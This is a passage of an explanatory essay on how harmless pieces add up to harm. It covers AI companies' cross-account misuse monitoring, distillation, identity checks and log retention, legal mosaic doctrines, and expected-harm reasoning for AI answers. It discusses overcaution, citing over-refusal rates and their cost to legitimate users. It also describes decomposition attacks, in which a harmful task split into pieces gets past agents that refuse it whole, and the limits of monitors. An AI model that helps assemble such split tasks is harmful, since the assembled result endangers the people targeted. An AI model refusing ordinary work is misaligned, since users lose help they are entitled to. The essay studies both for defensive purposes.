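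Anthropic also looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues' *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups similar conversations and has found coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. According to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Anthropic published no quantitative evaluation of the tool, so outsiders can't tell how much coordinated misuse it misses.

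### Mass copying of a model's abilities

The largest publicly described case of detection across accounts involves distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

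Many of the prompts were unremarkable. A typical one was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned conclusions. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy developer could reach. The repetition stood out, with variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also compared network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so monitoring can work while such a project is still under way.

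Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its account doesn't include a count of similar campaigns it missed. Copying is also unusually easy for a monitor to detect because it takes so many requests. In the tests of divided questions, a dozen or fewer answers were often enough to help, and a pattern in twelve requests is much harder to distinguish from coincidence than a pattern in millions.

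In response, Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also says it shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and vets some kinds of customers more strictly. Sharing these signs partly addresses the problem that each provider sees only its own requests.

### Checking who is asking

All these methods depend on linking requests that come from the same party. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service that cannot do this can stop more misuse only by refusing more ordinary users.

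Companies can make linkage more reliable by asking people to verify their identity before they do sensitive work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security specialists abilities that ordinary accounts don't have. The company's principle, stated in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people who give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and describes a model that refuses fewer requests from verified users.

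Individuals must pass a government ID check to get trusted access. Since September they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't set one up can still use ChatGPT but return to standard access. The passkey helps protect trusted accounts, which are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones.

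Verified access also reduces the base-rate problem. If only 20,000 of the million accounts in the example could use the most sensitive features, a monitor watching those features would raise about 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. Verified users can also expect fewer refusals, because the service can judge them by more than their questions. But an ID check doesn't establish good intentions, so the service still has to monitor the people it admits.

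The checks also have drawbacks. A student, hobbyist or researcher without accepted documents may be shut out of work that a large company's employee can do freely. Some people, such as a researcher investigating a government's spyware, have good reasons not to give their names. The stored identity documents could also attract thieves, since they are the kind of material that the GoldPickaxe criminals stole.

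### Who keeps the records

A monitor can judge requests together only if they have been stored. Many business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the AI company deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this option for its two most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from these models to be stored for at least 30 days, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. After that, the company deletes the data unless it must keep them for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty.

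Banks, law firms and health companies often can't accept such terms, because their own rules limit who may see clients' information. In August, OpenAI announced a different approach, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns in conversations that the customer stores itself or holds the encryption keys to. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the problem. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share more.

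CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in early September after businesses objected. The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems check a moving window of recent activity and send flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

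Both designs show that a company can monitor patterns without letting its employees read every conversation. They suit cases where the customer wants to catch the culprit, such as a thief using stolen passwords. They are less suited to dishonest customers, particularly in Anthropic's version, where the customer reviews its own flags, so it matters whom the company accepts as a customer. Neither announcement gives a false alarm rate, which outsiders would need to judge whether the monitoring is worthwhile.

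Both companies designed these arrangements for organisations. People with personal accounts usually can't store their own records or negotiate how long the company keeps them, though their conversations may cover illness, debt or a failing marriage. A longer record gives a monitor more evidence, but it also exposes more if someone steals it or a court demands it. Anthropic traced some of the copying to individual researchers by examining the metadata of their requests, and a company could identify a customer who has done nothing wrong in the same way. Services that hide users' identities from chatbot companies, like those that Pham and colleagues studied, protect against this but also remove the links between requests that a monitor needs.

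Nearly everyone whose records a company keeps is innocent, so the case for long records and identity checks is strongest where misuse could do the most damage and weakest for everyday questions. Anthropic's June policy partly followed this logic by applying only to the company's two most capable models, but for those models it treated requests for recipes the same as requests about viruses.

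## Laws and secrecy rules that count totals

Governments faced the problem of harmless pieces adding up to something harmful long before AI companies did. Their rules differ in what is counted, over what period, by whom, and how that person knows which pieces belong together.

### Secret collections of unclassified facts

US agencies can classify a collection of facts, which restricts it to people with a security clearance, even if every fact in it is unclassified. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify for classification and that the separate facts don't reveal. The Trump and Biden administrations kept the order, according to the Department of Justice's guide to freedom-of-information law. NASA's version of the rule, still in force in April 2025,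 appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Compilation*, 2013).

For example, an air base's delivery notices, training calendar and newsletter might all be public, but a table combining them could show when the base's aircraft can't fly. The rule has no minimum number of items and no time limit. An official with the authority to classify decides whether the combination reveals something new, and must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The pieces are easy to link because the agency has already put them in one place.

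Classifying a compilation protects only the agency's own collection. If every piece is public, someone else can assemble the same one. Classification is therefore most useful when outsiders would struggle to repeat the work behind the collection, such as an expert's choice of the ten facts that matter out of ten thousand. If a few easily found facts are enough to reveal the secret, the agency would have done better to classify one of them from the start, just as withholding one share protects a split secret. Large data stores make this harder to plan. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long followed government secrecy, reports that the US Navy told its staff to consider classifying compilations because it stores and transmits so much data.

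### The mosaic theory and its critics

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request US government records. An agency that wants to withhold a harmless-looking record can argue that an adversary might combine it with other information to work out a secret. This argument is called the mosaic theory. In 1980 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, compared such records to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Two years later FBI director William Webster described a test called Operation Mosaic. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2019 ruling in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, Webster reviewed how people could combine a released record with other releases, or with what they already knew, to expose the FBI's sources and investigations.

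The theory can hold even for very ordinary documents. In a 2017 case cited in the Justice Department's guide, a court let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of court rulings and other legal material. The court accepted that the printouts together could reveal secrets that no one would notice by reading each one separately. Any subscriber could presumably look up the same pages, but the selection might show what the government's lawyers were researching.

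The count here is much more open-ended than in classification by compilation. The agency counts everything an unknown adversary might already have or later obtain, with no time limit, and assumes that someone will link the pieces.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls the mosaic theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but controversial as an argument. Governments have used it to withhold records, stop people from speaking, and justify collecting private information. David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory in 2005, as a law student. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen also considered the theory essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove.

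No outcome can disprove an agency's claim that a record would help an adversary who has the other pieces. If an outsider can't see how the record would help, the agency can reply that the outsider lacks those pieces. If the agency releases the record and nothing happens, the adversary may still be waiting for the last piece. The same argument works for any record, so it gives no reason to withhold this one in particular. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything" and would attract agencies whose case for secrecy was weak. The worst example Pozen gave was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which a court let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings without considering what each hearing might reveal.

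The argument also leaves out the cumulative harm of secrecy. Journalists and voters learn by combining small facts too. In a ruling summarised in the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016), a judge noted that one form evaluating an FBI employee's handling of information requests was unlikely to be newsworthy, but that careful readers of many such forms could learn a great deal about how the FBI obeys the law. An agency that withholds many harmless records may therefore hide a failure that no single record shows.

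An agency could make its claim testable by telling a judge, in private if necessary, which secret is at risk and which other pieces an adversary probably has. Analysts who don't know the secret could then try to work it out from public material, and half of them would also get the disputed record. If both groups did equally well, that would be evidence that the record doesn't help an adversary. The Census Bureau ran this kind of test when it attacked its own tables, and critics could dispute the results because the Bureau published them.

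Such a test would not settle every case. A foreign intelligence service may have information that the analysts lack, and no agency could run a trial for every request. Courts also accept that any forecast of harm is partly speculative, which is reasonable because only releasing the record would remove the doubt. But a judge can still demand an explanation specific to the record. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that delay notice to the target. The court examined the mosaic argument for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. In 2005 Pozen knew of no other freedom-of-information case in which a requester had defeated the mosaic argument, but added that the government wins most national security cases anyway.

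### Search slips at the FBI

The same litigation over FBI records raised a problem also found in databases: a refusal can reveal what it is meant to protect. The law lets the FBI treat certain sensitive files as outside the Freedom of Information Act, so it can tell a requester that it found nothing. But its staff also list the files they found on a "search slip", and some requesters began asking for the slips.

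Releasing a slip could expose a file that the FBI had said did not exist. The FBI argued, according to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), that withholding only the slips that list such files would expose them too. It therefore withheld the slips for all investigative records, including harmless ones. This resembles what Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed for databases.

In 2016 Judge Randolph Moss called the FBI's problem serious but rejected its policy, because the FBI would have to withhold hundreds of unprotected records for every one that might reveal something. As a monitor, the policy would have had a precision below 1%. Lawfare reported that a year later Moss let the FBI withhold slips case by case when a skilled requester could use them to build a mosaic. But if the FBI withholds only the revealing slips, each refusal is again a clue, so it also has to withhold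 some harmless ones.

The case involved 58 requests from Ryan Shapiro, a doctoral student at MIT. The FBI's argument was stronger than most because it didn't depend on an unknown adversary who might combine the information. But historians and reporters also file many related requests, and a rule that treats persistence as a warning sign will obstruct the people who study an agency most closely.

### From 127 days of location data to two hours

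Courts have also used the mosaic theory against the government. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether police needed a warrant to track a suspect's car for weeks. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, it compared the problem to the mosaic theory that the government itself often invoked. Until then, according to Orin Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), courts had judged each step of an investigation individually, as a stateless monitor does. (The Fourth Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that limits searches.)

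In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2018) considered records showing which antennas a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. Without a warrant, the government had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days, or about 101 a day. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, which can reveal their doctors, politics and relationships, even though passers-by could have seen Timothy Carpenter at many of the places recorded. Before mobile phones, it was rarely practical for police to follow someone for so long. The Court decided that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

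The Supreme Court answered that question in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time it was robbed. Google supplied data without names for 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, so two hours could produce about 60 points. Removing the names offered little protection, because four far less precise points singled out nearly everyone in de Montjoye and colleagues' phone records.

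The government wanted a period of some hours during which police could obtain location data without conducting a search. The majority refused because even one trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, can be private, and because a time limit would be hard to apply. With a six-hour limit, for example, it would be unclear whether an officer could request a morning's data and then another six hours beginning half an hour later, or whether state and federal investigators would each get their own allowance. A company that monitors AI requests faces the same questions when it decides how long to keep a user's request history and which accounts to link.

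The majority's best argument is that police could choose the two hours afterwards from a complete record of someone's movements. The amount of data they took is therefore a poor measure of how much they were able to see. This makes a small request to a large database different from a brief observation on the street.

In dissent, Justice Alito argued that two hours can't show the whole of anyone's movements and that *Carpenter* had made duration matter. He also pointed out that the majority must still draw a line somewhere, because police can get bank records without a warrant even though those records can also reveal doctors and political donations. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the decision may mean the practical end of the mosaic theory in search law. That seems right for phone locations, since courts don't need to add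 up days of tracking if two hours are already a search. For purchases, web searches and other records that *Chatrie* didn't cover, courts may still have to decide whether records that are unprotected individually can be protected in combination.

### Fixed numbers

Other laws avoid such arguments by setting a number. In January 2025 the Justice Department issued *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), which limits deals that give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' data. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the amounts in its definition of "bulk" (*Bulk*, 2025), which the official online code still listed under *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* in July 2026. The table compares this rule, as it applies to biometric data, with the long-standing US rule on reporting cash.

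| | Bulk data rule | Cash reports |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | People whose biometric identifiers the deals cover | Dollars in cash |
| Threshold | More than 1,000 people | More than $10,000 |
| Period | The preceding 12 months | One business day |
| Who counts | The US company | The bank |
| What links the pieces | The same US and foreign parties | The bank's knowledge that the transactions are by or for one person |
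| Result | A ban, or permission with security conditions | A report to the Treasury |

If a company sells a foreign buyer the enrolled face data of 600 people in March and 600 others in October, both sales count toward a total of 1,200 people. A bank has to add a customer's $6,000 morning deposit to a $5,000 deposit that afternoon and report $11,000.

Fixed thresholds are clear because a company can count to 1,000 without judging anybody's motives, and an inspector can repeat the count. But the danger doesn't jump at the threshold. Data on 1,001 people is only 0.1% more than data on 1,000, yet only the larger sale falls under the rule. The thresholds also reflect rough judgments about how sensitive each kind of data is. L&E Global's *USA*, a guide for employers, lists thresholds of 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health data, which implies that one person's genome is as sensitive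 as 100 people's health data.

A threshold also applies only to what the rule counts. The data rule counts people, so a thick file on one person counts as one. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Biometric identifiers*, 2025), face images and voice prints count only if they are enrolled in a biometric system, and the templates that the system makes from them also count. The five photographs and the recording in the opening example would therefore not count. The rule also adds up deals between the same two parties, so a buyer with several unrelated suppliers has a separate total with each.

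Some rules drop the fixed threshold or add to it. The Justice Department set no minimum for government-related data, such as location data from sensitive official sites, which makes sense where the first few records could do most of the harm. The cash rules make it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal, and banks must also report some suspicious activity below $10,000. These additions to the cash rules require the judgments about motive that the threshold was supposed to avoid, because a shop that usually takes in a little under $10,000 a day can look much like someone evading the report.

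An arbitrary threshold matters less when crossing it has mild consequences. Reporting a large cash deposit doesn't stop it, and most honest customers hear nothing more about the report. Banning deposits above the same threshold would require far better evidence that such totals were dangerous.

### A ban on building face databases

The European Union's AI Act bans one way of building a collection, whatever its size. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Holla, stresses that all of these conditions must be met for the ban to apply. Enforcing the ban doesn't require counting pictures or linking requests, because the untargeted collection is itself the violation. This suits face databases well because each scraped photograph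 was already public, and few of the people pictured would ever learn that someone had copied their photo.

The conditions also leave many cases outside the ban. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the European Commission's guidelines exempt targeted scraping, such as a search for images of a particular criminal, and scraping that involves no AI. The ban therefore doesn't cover someone who gathers five pictures of one person. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, discusses another possible exception, for someone who scrapes faces to make deepfakes rather than to recognise people. Other laws, including data protection law, may still apply to these cases.

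The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, as Andrews reported in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*. National governments choose the authorities that enforce it, and the rules on those authorities began to apply only that August, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). There is little public evidence so far of penalties under the ban. The best-known penalties for scraping faces came earlier, under the EU's general data protection law. In 2022 the French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview AI, a US company with a search engine built on billions of scraped photographs, €20 million. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the law applied to it. The new ban will be just as hard to enforce against a company that keeps its staff, servers and money outside the EU.

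## How an AI model should weigh one request in a series

A law can set a threshold of 1,000 people or $10,000 and leave the counting to a company or a bank. An AI model has no agreed unit to count, often can't see what someone has asked elsewhere, and has to respond within seconds. It can still compare the likely harm from answering with the likely harm from refusing.

### The expected harm of one answer

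Whether a model should answer a request depends on what share of the people sending it have harmful aims, how much the answer would add to what those people already have, how bad the harm would be, and how much a refusal would hurt everyone else.

Suppose a million people send similar requests, and 100 of them are malicious. If the answer is an early piece of a harmful project and raises each malicious sender's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, answering everyone leads to 0.2 expected harms. If it is the last missing piece and raises that chance by 30 points, answering everyone leads to 30 expected harms. The two requests may look equally innocent, and the share of malicious senders is the same in both cases.

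Suppose refusing makes each of the other 999,900 people lose $3 worth of time finding the answer elsewhere, or about $3 million in total. Dividing that total by the expected number of harms gives the damage per harm above which refusing is better.

| | Early piece | Last missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for each malicious sender | 0.2 points | 30 points |
| Expected harms if everyone gets an answer | 0.2 | 30 |
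| Break-even damage per harm | about $15 million | about $100,000 |

On these figures, a model should answer both requests if the worst outcome is a stolen $1,000, and refuse both if it is an epidemic. For a $500,000 fraud, it should answer the first and refuse the second. But if malicious senders could find most of the last piece with a search engine, the gain might be 1 point instead of 30, and the break-even damage would rise to $3 million.

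The calculation assumes that small savings for a million people can outweigh a serious injury to one person. Anyone who rejects that assumption would refuse at a lower level of damage, especially since the victim gets none of the savings.

Knowing what someone has already asked can greatly change the result. Suppose a series of questions is 1,000 times as common among malicious senders as among others. The chance that a person who has asked them is malicious rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11, and the break-even damage for the last missing piece falls from $100,000 to $100.

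Earlier requests also help a model estimate how much its next answer adds. In each of the steady, threshold and front-loaded patterns described earlier, all five pieces together raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If someone is equally likely to hold anywhere from none to four of the pieces, the next one adds 10 points on average in every pattern. But if the person already holds three, the next adds 10 points in the steady pattern, 50 in the threshold pattern and 2 in the front-loaded one.

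### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

If every answer adds almost nothing, it can seem that no answer is to blame for the result. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) examined this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom has one victim and turns that victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

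Parfit called these people the Harmless Torturers and thought it absurd to conclude that they do nothing wrong. One explanation he offered was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky asks what makes an act one of the acts that together cause a harm. A torturer could reply that pressing the button made no difference, so it wasn't one of them. Parfit had proposed further rules for deciding who belongs to the group, but Nefsky notes that he later admitted they left out the acts he wanted to include.

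In a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that belonging to a group can't explain the wrong by itself. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Telling someone to "do your part" persuades them only if their pint might help. If showing solidarity were enough, they could hold up a supportive banner and keep the water. She thinks an act can help bring about a result even when it wouldn't change the result alone.

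By then Parfit had long since withdrawn the appeal to sets of acts. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), an unfinished draft, argues that the effects of single acts are enough. Pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing, and a thousand tiny increases add up to as much suffering as one large one. Parfit imagines a torturer's nephew who visits and finds the machines already half primed, by lightning, according to his uncle. The victims suffer the same whether lightning or other torturers did it, so Parfit thinks the cause doesn't affect whether the nephew may press the button.

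I find the later view more useful here, because it directs attention to what an answer adds.

A model should weigh what its next answer adds to the pieces someone already has, whether those came from a search engine, a rival model or the same conversation. Parfit warns that the effect of one more act can differ from the average effect, as it does when an answer supplies the last missing piece.

A single model that gives someone six answers also resembles the original torturers, who each turned one victim's switch many times, more than the Harmless Torturers. Its developer can't excuse it by saying that each answer added very little, because the same model gave all six. The puzzle about groups whose members each contribute only a little arises again when six companies' models give one answer each.

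Even very small risks matter when they are repeated many times. Parfit describes a nuclear engineer who ignores any one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophic fault. With many reactors and many components, the engineer would soon take that risk a million times. A widely used AI model is in a similar position, because the same small risk recurs across a huge number of conversations.

Averages can mislead, however. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, discusses an argument by the philosopher Mark Budolfson about shoppers. A shopper who knows how much slack a supply chain has may have good reason to think that one purchase is unlikely to change anything. Likewise, a person asking a beginner's question is probably far from finishing a dangerous project. This is a good reason for a model to consider what the conversation reveals about the person's progress, but it doesn't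 justify ignoring small effects when the model knows nothing about that progress.

The provider of a reasonable answer can still have duties afterwards. Nefsky recounts an example from Christopher Kutz in which one friend ruins a flower bed with a picnic blanket while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology or some help. Similarly, if someone misuses a model's sensible answer, the developer could owe investigators its cooperation.

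### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Under this approach, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others. It can do other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefits are large. When a task is split across several requests, the relevant group is everyone who would send the whole series. That group may be much smaller than the group who would send only the latest question, and a larger share of it may mean harm.

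In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. Both points matter when someone splits a task across several requests, because the result of the series can be foreseeable even when the result of one answer isn't. The history can also show an innocent reason for an odd request.

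OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models instead follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An expected-harm calculation would therefore matter most when OpenAI sets boundaries for its models. The model would use its judgment in cases those boundaries leave open.

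Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Splitting a task across requests produces many such cases. A more instructive example would show the same request after two different histories, with a different answer for each.

### Five photographs and a recording

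Suppose someone asks an AI agent with web access to collect five photographs of a named person's face and twenty seconds of that person's speech. The collection adds much more capability if the person has few photos or recordings online than if they are a famous actor. Users may also want to work with their own face and voice, which is usually harmless, though the agent can't easily confirm that the face and voice are the user's.

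Consent reduces the concern, but only for the use the person agreed to. An actor who signed a release for a video game hasn't agreed to phone calls made with a copy of their voice.

A stated purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can invent one, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did, but the model should still compare it with the request. A portrait painter needs photos from several angles but no voice recording, while someone making a talking portrait for a family party needs both and probably has pictures already. If the purpose doesn't require a particular person, a drawn face and a stock voice would be enough, so the model should take more care when the user insists on a named former partner or employer.

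Earlier requests can settle whether the agent should help. Collecting a person's photographs and voice recordings is much more suspicious after questions about the person's bank than after questions about birthday cakes. The first photograph and the first seconds of speech provide most of the gain in capability, so the agent has to consider this context at the first request for either.

The agent has options between full help and refusal. In the invented example below, 1,000 people ask for such a collection about a private person. Of these, 950 are honest and 50 plan an impersonation. The full collection raises each impostor's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

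| Response | Honest people helped | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 950 | 5 |
| Ask about the purpose, then answer | 900 | 4 |
| Help in part | 600 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Asking puts off 50 honest people and 10 impostors, while the other 40 impostors lie. The model could help in part by working only with files the person has agreed to share. This still suits many honest users but adds only 1 point to an impostor's chances.

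Asking about the purpose instead of answering in full leaves 50 honest people without help for each harm prevented. Giving partial help instead of asking leaves about 86 more without help for each additional harm prevented, and refusing instead of giving partial help leaves another 1,200. Partial help is therefore best if one impersonation is between 86 and 1,200 times as bad as one honest person going without help. If going without help costs $10, the average loss of $1,700 that the Bangladeshi emergency team reported for one group's victims is 170 times as large, which is within that range. For a famous actor, the gain might be 0.1 points instead of 10. Asking about the purpose would then leave 5,000 honest people without help for each harm prevented, so the agent should answer without asking.

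Partial help is rarely the ideal response to any particular person, since an honest user should get more and an impostor less. It can still be right when the model can't tell which one it is dealing with, as an example from Parfit shows. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. Closing the correct floodgate saves all ten, closing the wrong one saves nobody, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is never the best choice in hindsight, but closing it saves nine people, while guessing between the other two saves five on average.

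### The objection that a model can't see enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information to judge misuse. A phishing email may just tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is by refusing to write any emails. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation by summarising true stories that someone else puts in a misleading context.

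They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model. They also think it is easier to review an account afterwards, because a reviewer can consider hundreds of requests together and may have evidence of an actual attack. For the photographs, the equivalent defences are a bank's registered devices and a relative's habit of calling back.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but rejects its blanket claim. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system, and deciding where each belongs takes care.

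The reply is right about severe harms, because a model doesn't need to know one person's purpose to refuse a request that would be too dangerous to grant to everyone who might send it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept similar reasoning in one case. They note that a model can't tell whether a sexual image of someone is consensual, but they consider refusing to generate any nudes a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write emails.

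Their objection is much stronger for divided tasks. Most of the agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful tasks when they received them whole, but few when they received them in pieces. A model that sees only one piece can't be expected to do much better without also refusing a lot of ordinary work. Memory and long conversations give it more context, but it still can't see what someone asked another company's model.

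### The cost of refusing too often

Refusals can harm people too. Someone who has just received a suspicious call may need to know how voice cloning works, and a nurse may need to know which doses are dangerous. This harm is easy to overlook because most refusals waste only a few minutes. Parfit gives the example of commuters who each save time by driving but delay a thousand others by two seconds. If everyone dismisses such delays as trivial, everyone loses a lot of time. Small losses from refusals therefore matter for the same reason that small contributions to harm do.

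Recent tests suggest that these losses can be large. When Ko and colleagues told models not to identify people, Claude 4.5 completed fewer than half of the tasks that asked for a named person's record. GPT-5 completed most of those tasks, yet identified people just as rarely. Brown and colleagues' monitor refused 4.3% of benign conversations at its more sensitive setting. At that rate, someone with 50 benign conversations would have an 89% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent.

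Mistaken refusals would fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security testers and virologists, so an average refusal rate can look acceptable while a model is almost useless to a few professions. Developers could report refusal rates for those groups separately, and models could explain what they are withholding so honest users know where else to look.

### Agents that collect the data themselves

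An agent that gathers personal data combines the pieces itself, so it doesn't have to guess whether they will be combined. It can leave out details that the task doesn't need, or report totals instead of individual profiles. For example, an agent comparing salaries across a profession doesn't need to keep names. Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes link a person's records without being asked, so this restraint matters even for innocent requests.

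The problem is harder when several agents each hold part of the data. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, simulated an organisation whose agents each had one table. In one example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases and a third lists insurance claims. None reveals much alone, but together they show that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his heart at home.

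The researchers used 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to draw. An attacking agent questioned the defending agents one at a time, following a correct plan the researchers supplied. The table shows how often the defending agents kept the sensitive conclusion from the attacker and how often the harmless tasks still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: leaks blocked | Qwen3-32B: harmless tasks completed | GPT-5: leaks blocked | GPT-5: harmless tasks completed |
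|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| With a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Also estimating what the asker already knows | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Sharing histories and voting | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Seeing past questions helped GPT-5 but not the smaller Qwen model. Similarly, seeing users' records helped a large monitor more than a small one. Qwen became far more protective when it estimated what the asker already knew, but it also completed about a sixth fewer harmless tasks. If 10 of 1,000 requests were sensitive, adding this estimate would block about 6 more leaks than reasoning alone but lose about 117 harmless tasks.

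Sharing histories worked better. Each agent could see what the others had been asked and had answered, and a single vote against answering blocked the reply. This stopped nearly as many leaks without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed, but it was still far from reliable. With the best combination of model and defence that Patil and colleagues tested, the harmless task succeeded and the matching sensitive one failed completely 61.8% of the time.

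A real organisation might do worse. All the defences except plain reasoning were given a list of the combinations to protect, and few organisations could write a complete one. The attacker was also a fairly small model, though it had the advantage of a ready-made plan. Sharing histories puts the agents' separate answers in one record, so anyone who broke into it could find the pieces already collected.
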